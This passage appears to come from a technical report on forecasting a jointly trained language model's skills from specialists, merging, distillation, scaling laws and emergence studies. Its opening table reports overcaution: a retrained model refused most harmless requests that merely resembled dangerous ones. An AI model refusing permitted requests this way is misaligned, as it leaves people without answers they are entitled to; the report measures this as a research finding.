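| Model | Science | Coding | Safety | Harmless requests answered |
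|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Only the matching skill merged | 34.8 | 46.7 | 89.3 | n/a |
| All three skills merged | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
| Retrained on everything | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |

The last column covers harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The merged model answered nearly all of them, while the retrained model refused most. Retraining with only the safety data added cut the share of answers by about 40%, so much of this difference comes from how the model learned to refuse, not from an interaction between the three skills.

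The science score fell below the general model's when all three skills were merged. To find the cause, the researchers merged the skills in pairs. The science score was 31.6 with science and safety, 32.1 with science and coding, and only 18.8 with safety and coding. If there is no interaction that appears only when all three skills are present, the single and paired results determine the triple:

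S(ABC) = S(AB) + S(AC) + S(BC) − S(A) − S(B) − S(C) + S(0)

For science, this formula predicts a score of 25.0, and the merged model actually scored 26.6. Adding up the three single effects would have given a less accurate prediction of 29.7. The formula's predictions for coding (47.1) and safety (83.2) are also within two points of the merged model's scores. Pairs therefore predicted the triple quite well here, though merging takes so little computation that a developer could have tested the triple directly. The harder question is whether pairs also predict the result of joint training.

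### Teaching one student from several specialists

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student receives a prompt from some domain, such as mathematics, and writes its own answer. The specialist for that domain then calculates, at each position in the answer, how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that the specialist considers more likely and lowers it for tokens that the specialist considers less likely. If the student gives token *v* the probability p(v) and the specialist gives it q(v), a common choice for the loss at that position is

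D = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens, and the loss is zero when the two models' probabilities match exactly. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the specialist gives each 0.5, the loss is about 0.19. "On-policy" means that the student generates the text. The specialist therefore corrects mistakes the student makes, whereas fine-tuning the student on the specialist's answers would only show it situations that arise in the specialist's own text.

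The student learns from finished specialists instead of their pooled data, so it is not quite the joint model of the running example. If it matches every specialist, one network of that size can hold all the skills, but joint training on the pooled data might still not produce them.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, measured how much of the specialists' improvement a student recovers. The recovery rate is the student's average gain divided by the specialists' average gain, with each specialist tested only on its own skill. In an industrial setting, they trained six specialists from a model with 35 billion parameters, in areas such as general reasoning, instruction following and business tasks that require tools. They repeated the comparison with a four-billion-parameter model and five specialists in medicine, law, finance, instruction following and tool use, using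 only public data:

| Model | Industrial, average score | Industrial, recovery | Public, average score | Public, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% | 44.1 | 0% |
| Averaged weights | 70.96 | 24.1% | 51.1 | 26.1% |
| Basic distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% | 63.2 | 71.0% |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% | 70.4 | 97.5% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% | 71.0 | 100% |

Recovery from the same six specialists was 24%, 30% or 97%, depending on how the researchers combined them. No formula based only on the specialists' scores could have predicted all three outcomes. On the industrial tasks, though, the specialists' average would have seemed an accurate forecast in every case, with an error of at most 2.7 points for the methods in the table, because the specialists had improved by only 3.6 points. On the public tasks, where they had improved by 27 points, the same forecast would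 have been almost 20 points too high for the averaged model.

Several details of the recipe had large effects on recovery. Liang and colleagues started the student from the average of the specialists' weights and the original model's. When they started from the original model instead, recovery before the final stage fell from 91.3% to 71.4%. They trained on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the student did not, and choosing questions at random lowered recovery by 13.9 points. They also gave each specialist equal weight in the loss. When they averaged over all tokens instead, skills with long answers dominated and recovery fell by 30.6 points. A frozen copy of the student's starting point served as an extra teacher to limit how far the student drifted, and removing it lowered recovery by almost as much.

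Basic distillation averaged over tokens, so skills with longer answers received more weight. Answers to the business tasks with tools were about 5,400 tokens long on average, compared with 1,100 for visual perception, but the score on the business tasks still fell from 72.90 to 69.26.

Distillation seems to be harder when a specialist has moved far from the student. Liang and colleagues measured this distance by comparing each model's 32 most likely tokens at the same position. The overlap at the start ranged from 69% for general reasoning, the skill that lagged after the main stage, to 86% for perception. A developer can measure overlap before distillation with little compute, but it does not reliably predict which recipe will produce the stronger student. Random questions gave more overlap than the selected ones but produced a weaker student.

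### Pooled data, larger teachers and other variations

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned a model directly on pooled data, which is closer to the joint model in the running example. Their models handled images and text in five domains, including science questions, documents and computer screens. The pooled model scored 2.4 to 8.2 points below the matching specialist in every domain, and averaged 65.9 compared with 70.9 for the specialists.

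Interference between the domains is only one possible reason. The specialists were also trained with reinforcement learning, while the pooled model was not. Two of the five specialists started from models already fine-tuned on several domains, so their skills were not trained separately. A specialist that has already been trained on other domains is likely to predict a joint model better, but it provides less evidence about whether separately trained skills are enough to make that prediction.

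Merging worked much better here than in Liang's or Morrison's experiments. Averaging the weight changes recovered 74% of the improvement from the base model to the specialists, and 50 steps of distillation then raised the average score from 67.6 to 69.8. On tasks about physical surroundings, the distilled model scored 57.1, slightly more than the specialist's 56.0. So the specialists' scores are not a strict upper limit for a single model, even one that learns from them.

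The student's size relative to its teachers also matters. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) tested a student with 1.7 billion parameters, using teachers of either the same size or eight billion parameters. With teachers of the same size, four training methods recovered between 96.3% and 98.3% of the specialists' performance on agent tasks. With the larger teachers, recovery ranged from 73.3% to 99.3%. The method with the highest recovery, fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, also lost 14.8 points on tasks outside the training domains, compared with 3.3 for multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't rule out damage to skills that no specialist represents.

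How often a model practices each domain can determine which skill comes out best. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) compared three ways of sampling prompts, using the same kind of distillation. One brought the student closest to the mathematics specialist, another to the code specialist and the third to the instruction-following specialist. On a scale where the initial distance is 1, the final distance for instruction following was 0.277 with the best method and 1.636 with the worst, which left the student further from the specialist than it had started.

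### What large developers report

Some of the largest open models now use specialists in this way. For *DeepSeek-V4*, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation then entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous pipeline. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of teachers at more than ten. DeepSeek's decision suggests that it found separate training followed by distillation at least as practical as training on all the domains together, but it doesn't show how close the final model came to the specialists.

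NVIDIA uses a similar method. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes general fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, followed by specialized teacher training and repeated rounds of distillation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later model for which 30% of the distillation data went to one specialist, 20% went to each of three others, and the remaining 10% anchored the student to its own earlier behaviour. These shares are another choice that cannot be inferred from the specialists' scores.

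There are few public figures for the gap between specialists and the final model. Liang and colleagues complain that industrial reports describe their pipelines but offer little analysis of why the design choices work. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) discusses the gap but gives no figure for it. It says that combining the specialists "inevitably incurs a slight performance degradation" and attributes this to limited capacity and interference between domains. If that is typical, the specialists' scores should slightly overestimate the final model's. But Liang's and Chang's student models beat a specialist in some domains, so "inevitably" is probably too strong for individual skills.

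### Reinforcement learning on one, two and three domains

Distillation depends on specialists that already exist. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, tested joint training directly by applying reinforcement learning to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with every combination of mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The average scores in each domain were:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
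|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| Mathematics | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 |
| Code and puzzles | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 |
| All three | 49.75 | 73.63 | 49.73 |

With all eight subsets available, it is possible to check how well different forecasts would have predicted the model trained on all three:

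| Forecast | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the matching specialist | 47.5 | 74.0 | 62.0 |
| Sum of the three specialists' gains | 51.2 | 74.6 | 88.8 |
| Formula with pairwise interactions | 55.4 | 52.8 | 32.4 |
| Average of the two pairs that include the skill | 48.5 | 75.0 | 52.5 |
| Actual score | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

The pairwise formula worked for the merged models but predicts poorly here. Its average error is about 15 points, three times that of the forecast from matching specialists, even though the formula uses more training runs.

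Much of the problem comes from one result: training on mathematics and puzzles lowered the code score to 44.90, although neither kind of data did much harm alone. The score fell from 70.12 to 25.00 on one programming test, HumanEval, but stayed at 64.80 on the other, MBPP. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts included none, so the model may have lost the expected answer format rather than the ability to program. The pairwise formula includes the fall as an effect of combining mathematics with puzzles that would persist when code data is added, but in the model trained on all three, the code data apparently prevented it.

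Similar effects appeared within mathematics. Li and colleagues' mathematics data consisted of ordinary problems and Countdown number puzzles. Training on Countdown alone cut the average code score to 29.59, and training on the ordinary problems alone cut it to 60.60. Training on both gave 64.23, better than either. Treating the two datasets as separate skills and adding their effects would have given a prediction of 22.7.

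Adding up the specialists' gains fails to predict the joint model's puzzle scores because it counts the same improvement more than once. On Zebra, one of the two puzzle tests, the base model solved 0.27% of the puzzles. Training on mathematics raised this to 18% and training on code raised it to 31%, although neither training set contained puzzles. Both specialists probably learned something general, such as how to follow instructions or present an answer, which the joint model needs to learn only once.

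Averaging the results of the two pairs that include a skill gives the best forecast in the table, with errors of at most three points. These pairs show how the skill performs alongside one competing skill, and they leave out the misleading result for code. But the rule has no theory behind it, and three numbers from one experiment are weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

The experiment has other limits. Li and colleagues used different training settings whenever the data included mathematics, so the code specialist and the model trained on mathematics and code differ in more than their data. One of the three mathematics tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems. The model trained on all three domains solved seven and the model trained on mathematics and puzzles solved three, a difference that shifts the mathematics average by more than four points. Scores can also depend heavily on the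 prompt format, so testing a specialist in the wrong format would make its score useless for predicting the joint model's. One puzzle-trained model, which started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, solved 73.2% of the problems on another mathematics test with the prompt format used in training, and 1.8% with a different one.

### The order of training

When a developer trains a model on several skills one after another, the order can change the resulting model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 examples from each domain. They trained on each domain alone, on every pair in both orders, and on each of two three-domain sets in all six orders.

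Science and mathematics interacted most strongly, and the effect depended on the order of training. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on a science test. Training it on mathematics afterwards lowered the score to 25.4%, while a model trained on mathematics before science scored 40.8%.

To see whether ordered pairs predict ordered triples, start from the score of the single-domain model and add the change that each of the other two domains caused when it came before or after. For mathematics, science and logic, this gives the following forecasts, with the actual scores after the slash:

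| Order of training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, mathematics, science | 83.4 / 84.0 | 40.6 / 36.7 | 80.9 / 87.3 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.9 / 77.0 | 25.2 / 29.3 | 80.9 / 81.7 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.7 / 82.6 | 40.6 / 35.9 | 82.7 / 83.0 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.7 / 82.8 | 40.0 / 38.0 | 80.2 / 75.9 |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 77.9 / 78.0 | 24.6 / 30.4 | 78.4 / 76.2 |
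| Science, mathematics, logic | 77.2 / 78.2 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 80.2 / 63.8 |

Forecasts from the pairs are accurate to within about a point for mathematics. For science, they are off by two to six points but correctly rank all three orders with mathematics before science above the other three. For logic, most forecasts are reasonable and one is badly wrong. Training on mathematics before logic had almost no effect on the logic score, and training on science before logic lowered it by 7.6 points, but training on science, then mathematics, then logic lowered it by 24.3 points, a drop that testing every pair would not have revealed.

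Mixing the three domains throughout training gave 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic. The single-domain models scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% in their own domains, so they predicted the mixed model better than some of the models trained on the domains in sequence. The gain on logic may be less impressive than it looks, because the logic specialist reached 97.7% in the accuracy records from training. However, those records are not directly comparable with the final scores, since the mathematics specialist scored much lower in them than in the final comparison.

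The training records also show why adding gains fails for mathematics. Accuracy on a mathematics test started at about 40% and rose by 25.7 points with mathematics data, 24.2 with logic, 20.8 with science and 18.2 with puzzles. Adding the first three gains to the starting accuracy would predict a score above 100%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning in any domain helps it use that knowledge.

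Developers who train in sequence can try to repair the losses afterwards. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a recovery stage in which the newest model learns from its own earlier versions. For each domain's prompts, the teacher is the version saved at the end of that domain's training. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 also includes distillation among its reinforcement learning stages. For such pipelines, the best forecast for a skill may be the model's score just after training on it, adjusted for how much the recovery stage usually restores.

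## Forecasting the full model from smaller ones

Developers can train small models on the full data mixture and extrapolate their scores to a larger model, which avoids the need for specialists. Each small model is trained on mathematics, code and tool use together, so its scores include whatever interactions the mixture produces at that size. The method can work across large differences in compute. As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, using about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. However, individual problems did not always follow the smooth average trend.

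Forecasts from small models and forecasts from specialists share two weaknesses. First, both need models that already show some of the ability. If every small model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend, just as there is nothing to add up if every specialist scores zero. Second, interactions between skills can change with scale. In Aghajanyan's experiments, speech and text interfered with each other in small models but helped each other in a large one, so a small jointly trained model can wrongly predict whether two skills will help or hurt each other in the full model.

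### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. If such abilities are common, this extrapolation fails in the cases that matter most for safety.

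Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the way researchers score the answers creates the jumps. Suppose a model with *N* parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α per token, where *c* is positive and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The model then gives the correct token a probability of exp(−(N/c)^α). If the test requires *L* correct tokens in a row and the errors are independent, then

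accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

This is the product rule applied to tokens. For an answer with five tokens, it gives:

| Probability of each correct token | Accuracy on the whole answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

As models get larger, their accuracy stays low and then climbs steeply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand on average has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems.

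Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that had supplied many of the reported cases. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under either an exact-match metric or a multiple-choice grade of one or zero.

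Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave opposing evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four tests were two collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in both languages.

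Du and colleagues still found the threshold for the exam questions when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, which can change gradually. The result was less clear with another continuous metric, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), which had already been improving before the threshold. They argue that this early change need not mean the model was getting better at the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found a threshold with a continuous metric, on MMLU and on a test of common sense called CommonsenseQA. They add that the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in many practical settings. For example, a program that is nearly right may still not run.

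### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the score calculation stage by stage, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log probability the model gives the correct answer among all possible continuations. It then divides the answer's probability by the total for the listed answers, and finally gives one point if the correct answer has the largest share.

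For about 90% of a set of hard science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed answers lowered the share to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy lowered it further. Using the Brier score instead did not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

For example, suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, but it scores zero on the question and the small model scores one. To forecast the score, a developer has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and the scaling law for the loss does not include those probabilities. This weakens one part of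 Du's evidence, since a continuous metric can still hide smooth progress on the correct answer.

The dispute has narrowed since then, but researchers have not settled it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Some of the remaining jumps appear between training runs. Among models that differ only in their random starting point, some can have the ability while others lack it, even though the average over many runs rises gradually.

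*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers test claims of emergence by using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking inside the network for signs of progress before the visible jump in performance. Often some measurement of the small models changes before the ability appears, but a developer who has not yet seen the large model may not know which measurement to trust.

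### Forecasting in two steps

If the loss on a task changes more smoothly than the accuracy, a developer can predict the loss and then convert it to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* for two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion.

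Their ladder consisted of 16 small models trained on the same data mixture as the targets. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four lengths of training for each. Together, the 16 models took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. From their results, Bhagia and colleagues fitted two formulas for each test. One has the same form as the Chinchilla scaling law and predicts the loss on the correct answers from the number of parameters and training tokens. The other converts this loss, *L*, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

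accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constant *b* is the level the curve approaches at one end, *a* is the distance between its two ends, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint, and *k* sets its direction and steepness. An S-shaped curve suits a test on which weak models guess and strong models get nearly everything right.

The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the eight tests, including MMLU, both forecasts were within two points. The errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the true values, show where the forecasts went wrong:

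| Test | Error in the loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error of the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

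Either step can fail, and the two errors may add up, as they did on ARC-Challenge, or partly cancel, as on Social IQa. The developer gets some warning of a poor forecast. Bhagia and colleagues compared the last ten saved versions of one of their largest small models and found that the tests on which its loss fluctuated most were generally those with the worst forecasts for the targets (a correlation of 0.82).

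The researchers also made the task easier to forecast by having their models score the full text of each possible answer. In the more usual format, the model sees all the answers and picks a letter. Models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, so knowledge that was predictable with full-text scoring looked emergent in the letter format. The ladder stops at 1.3 billion, so the developer could have learned little about the targets from its accuracy in the letter format.

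### A direct formula

Krajewski and colleagues dispute the need for two steps. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and fitted accuracy *Q* directly to the training compute *C*:

−log Q = A/C^α

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The formula assumes a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, though another version lets the ratio vary.

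This law can produce what looks like emergence. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 30%, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. A model with a hundredth of its compute would score 0.8%, and one with a tenth would score 9%. A model with ten times its compute would score 55%, and one with a hundred times would score 74%. A developer who saw only the 0.8% score might think the ability was absent.

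Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to their smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a direct comparison, their law was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step formulas often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

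Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in one step, the average error was more than 30 points. Part of the difference is probably that they extrapolated further. Their targets had roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, compared with 6.7 times in Krajewski's test. Krajewski and colleagues also left out results within five points of chance when fitting their law. This removes the noisiest data, but the law can't be applied to a test until some model has clearly passed chance on it.

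In one of Krajewski's experiments, the researchers trained another series of models only on C4, a collection of web text. Accuracy still followed the law closely on eight general tests but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Forecasts by scale therefore hold only for the data mixture used to train the small models. If that mixture leaves out a skill, extending the curve will not predict the effect of adding it.

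### How many tasks scale predictably?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks. It counted a task as predictable if accuracy had a close linear relationship with a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified. On each of the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

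The text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked like better training data than C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. The experimental setup also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy both rose and fell as scale increased in one published study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

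The 39% figure depends on this sample of tasks and on requiring a linear fit. A task with a sudden improvement fails that requirement, although an S-shaped curve might fit it well once some models are past the jump. Krajewski's more favourable results come from 12 popular tests, one training recipe and a fairly short extrapolation. Together, the two papers suggest that a developer can forecast results on many standard tests, but should not assume that a new test will behave the same way.

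To handle this variety, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. The network was trained on the histories of 144 training runs to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from the probabilities the model gives to individual words. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped laws, even though those laws received the true future loss. The S-shaped laws' errors were about four times as large on model families missing from the fitting data as on familiar ones. However, the network requires data from the first 20% of the run it is predicting, so a developer can't use it to forecast a large run before starting it.

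### Equal loss, equal abilities

A developer may be able to compare two ways of building a model without predicting every score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a regularity it calls the perplexity–capability correspondence. Two models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal perplexity, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Du's curves show the same pattern for model size. The architecture that reaches a given loss with less compute will then reach any ability with less compute, including abilities that nobody can forecast.

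The researchers checked this assumption while comparing two transformer designs that place a stabilizing operation at different points in each layer. On several simple tests, both designs' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss.

The correspondence fails when the data changes, which limits its use here. A mathematics specialist and a joint model have different training data, so equal perplexity on a given text does not imply equal abilities. The same problem arises when a developer adds code to a mixture and wants to predict the new model's abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* acknowledges this limit and recommends its method for improving models on fixed data, not for choosing the data.

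Its results also suggest caution with small experiments on skills, because small models were very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers could not find a reliable scaling law with four or 16 settings per model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. If an experimenter tunes small specialists better than the small joint model, the joint model's lower score may look like interference between skills.

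Scaling laws fitted to well-tuned models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss well for models about ten times larger. Their predictions for even larger models were unreliable because independent fits disagreed, mainly in their estimates of the loss that remains however large the model becomes.

### Fine-tuning to see an ability early

Snell and colleagues combine forecasting from scale with skill-specific training by fine-tuning small models on a task. They asked whether models that all perform at chance before fine-tuning can be used to predict when larger models will succeed. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, meaning earlier in training or at a smaller size, than the same kind of model given only a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning data, this happens at an even higher loss.

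They describe performance with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

*L* is the model's pretraining loss and *B* is the score from guessing. *E* is the point of emergence, the loss below which the score starts to improve. With *D* fine-tuning examples, this point is

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune saved versions of a small model on different amounts of data, find where each line begins to rise, and fit *k*, α and *C*. They then reduce *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, and the formula gives the loss at which a larger model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

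To test the method, they fitted the formula to versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, with 3 billion parameters and checked it on versions with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The method succeeded on all four tasks they tried. They then removed the most capable small models from the fit to see how early a forecast could work:

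| Task | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These distances are much shorter than the factor of a thousand for GPT-4 on HumanEval, but that forecast started from models that could already solve some of the problems. Snell had to forecast an ability from models that did not yet show it in ordinary testing.

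The same approach can forecast the effect of changing the training data, which extending a single scaling curve cannot do. Two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their pretraining data, and the small models correctly predicted which would improve on MMLU first.

Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16%. The method predicted that the family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion, so nobody can check the forecast. A small error in loss can matter a lot here, because the predicted point was only about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, yet reaching it would take a model more than four times as large. An error of 0.1 nats, which counts as a success, could cover a large part of that gap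 in loss.

### What a fine-tuned model shows about the joint model

Unlike the specialists in the running example, each specialist in this method is fine-tuned from a model pretrained on the full mixture, and it trains on the task that the developer wants to forecast. The developer looks at how the point where improvement begins shifts as the amount of fine-tuning data changes, rather than treating the specialist's score as a direct estimate of the larger model's score.

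The method may therefore help to forecast performance on tasks that combine skills. If separate specialists in mathematics, code and tool use each fail a task that needs all three skills, their scores give a developer little to extrapolate from. The developer could instead take small models trained on all three skills, fine-tune them on the combined task, and see whether the ability appears early. But Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a model has to combine many skills, as software agents do. Their four test tasks do not settle whether this is true, and the forecast for the harder programming problems has not been checked.

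The method also cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought of, because it needs training examples and a test for that ability. It forecasts when improvement begins, but not how fast performance rises afterwards. It is also unclear why fine-tuning works. It may bring out a hidden ability that the small model already has, or it may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway. In the first case, a failed fine-tuning run would be better evidence that the ability is absent.

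### Skills inferred from many models' scores

Another group of methods uses the scores of models that other developers have already trained. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, look for a few hidden factors behind many benchmark scores. In a simple version, a model's score on test *j* depends on its levels of the hidden skills, z₁, z₂ and so on:

score on test j = σ(w_j1 z₁ + w_j2 z₂ + … + b_j)

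Here σ is an S-shaped function, and the weights *w* describe how much the test depends on each skill. Within a family of models, each skill level rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill.

Ruan and colleagues found that three factors explained about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across about 100 public models, and that the first alone explained about 80%. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. Sloth, a later method, infers skills such as reasoning and instruction following from public scores. This lets it forecast a large model's performance even when the only data from that model's family comes from a small one. According to Bhagia and colleagues, using data from many families makes the forecasts less accurate for a developer working on one family.

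ADeLe (2025) rates each question on 18 scales covering the kinds of reasoning and knowledge it demands. It then uses a model's past answers to estimate how demanding a question the model can handle on each scale. The resulting profile can predict success on individual questions, including those from new benchmarks. The scales come from people's descriptions of what a question requires, so they may not match the sets of data that teach each skill.

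Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used several thousand models to study the less specific question of how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below. With 10^24 arithmetic operations of pretraining, this limit was 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard mathematics problems. Limits fitted to older models held up well for newer ones on four of the tests, where the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit at the same compute.

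Zhang and colleagues also found that models without post-training were already close to the limit on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A forecast based on small pretrained models may therefore miss much of what post-training adds to these two skills, which developers often train with specialists.

The correlations between skills come almost entirely from models trained on broad mixtures, so the small number of factors doesn't show that one skill can stand in for another. When developers add compute and data to such a model, its mathematics and code scores tend to rise together. Suppose three of these models score 20, 40 and 60 on mathematics and the same on code. A single factor explains all six scores, and a mathematics score of 60 implies a code score of 60. But this correlation depends on how the three models were trained, and a model trained only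 on mathematics might also score 60 on mathematics but 22 on code.

Real specialists break the pattern in this way. Morrison's mathematics specialist gained more than 30 points on mathematics and lost more than five on tool use. Krajewski's models trained only on web text improved on general tests but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A factor model fitted to ordinary joint models would be based on few cases like these. To learn how separately trained skills relate to a joint model's scores, researchers would have to include specialists in the data, along with joint models trained on the same skill subsets.

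## Tests of component skills as warnings of dangerous abilities

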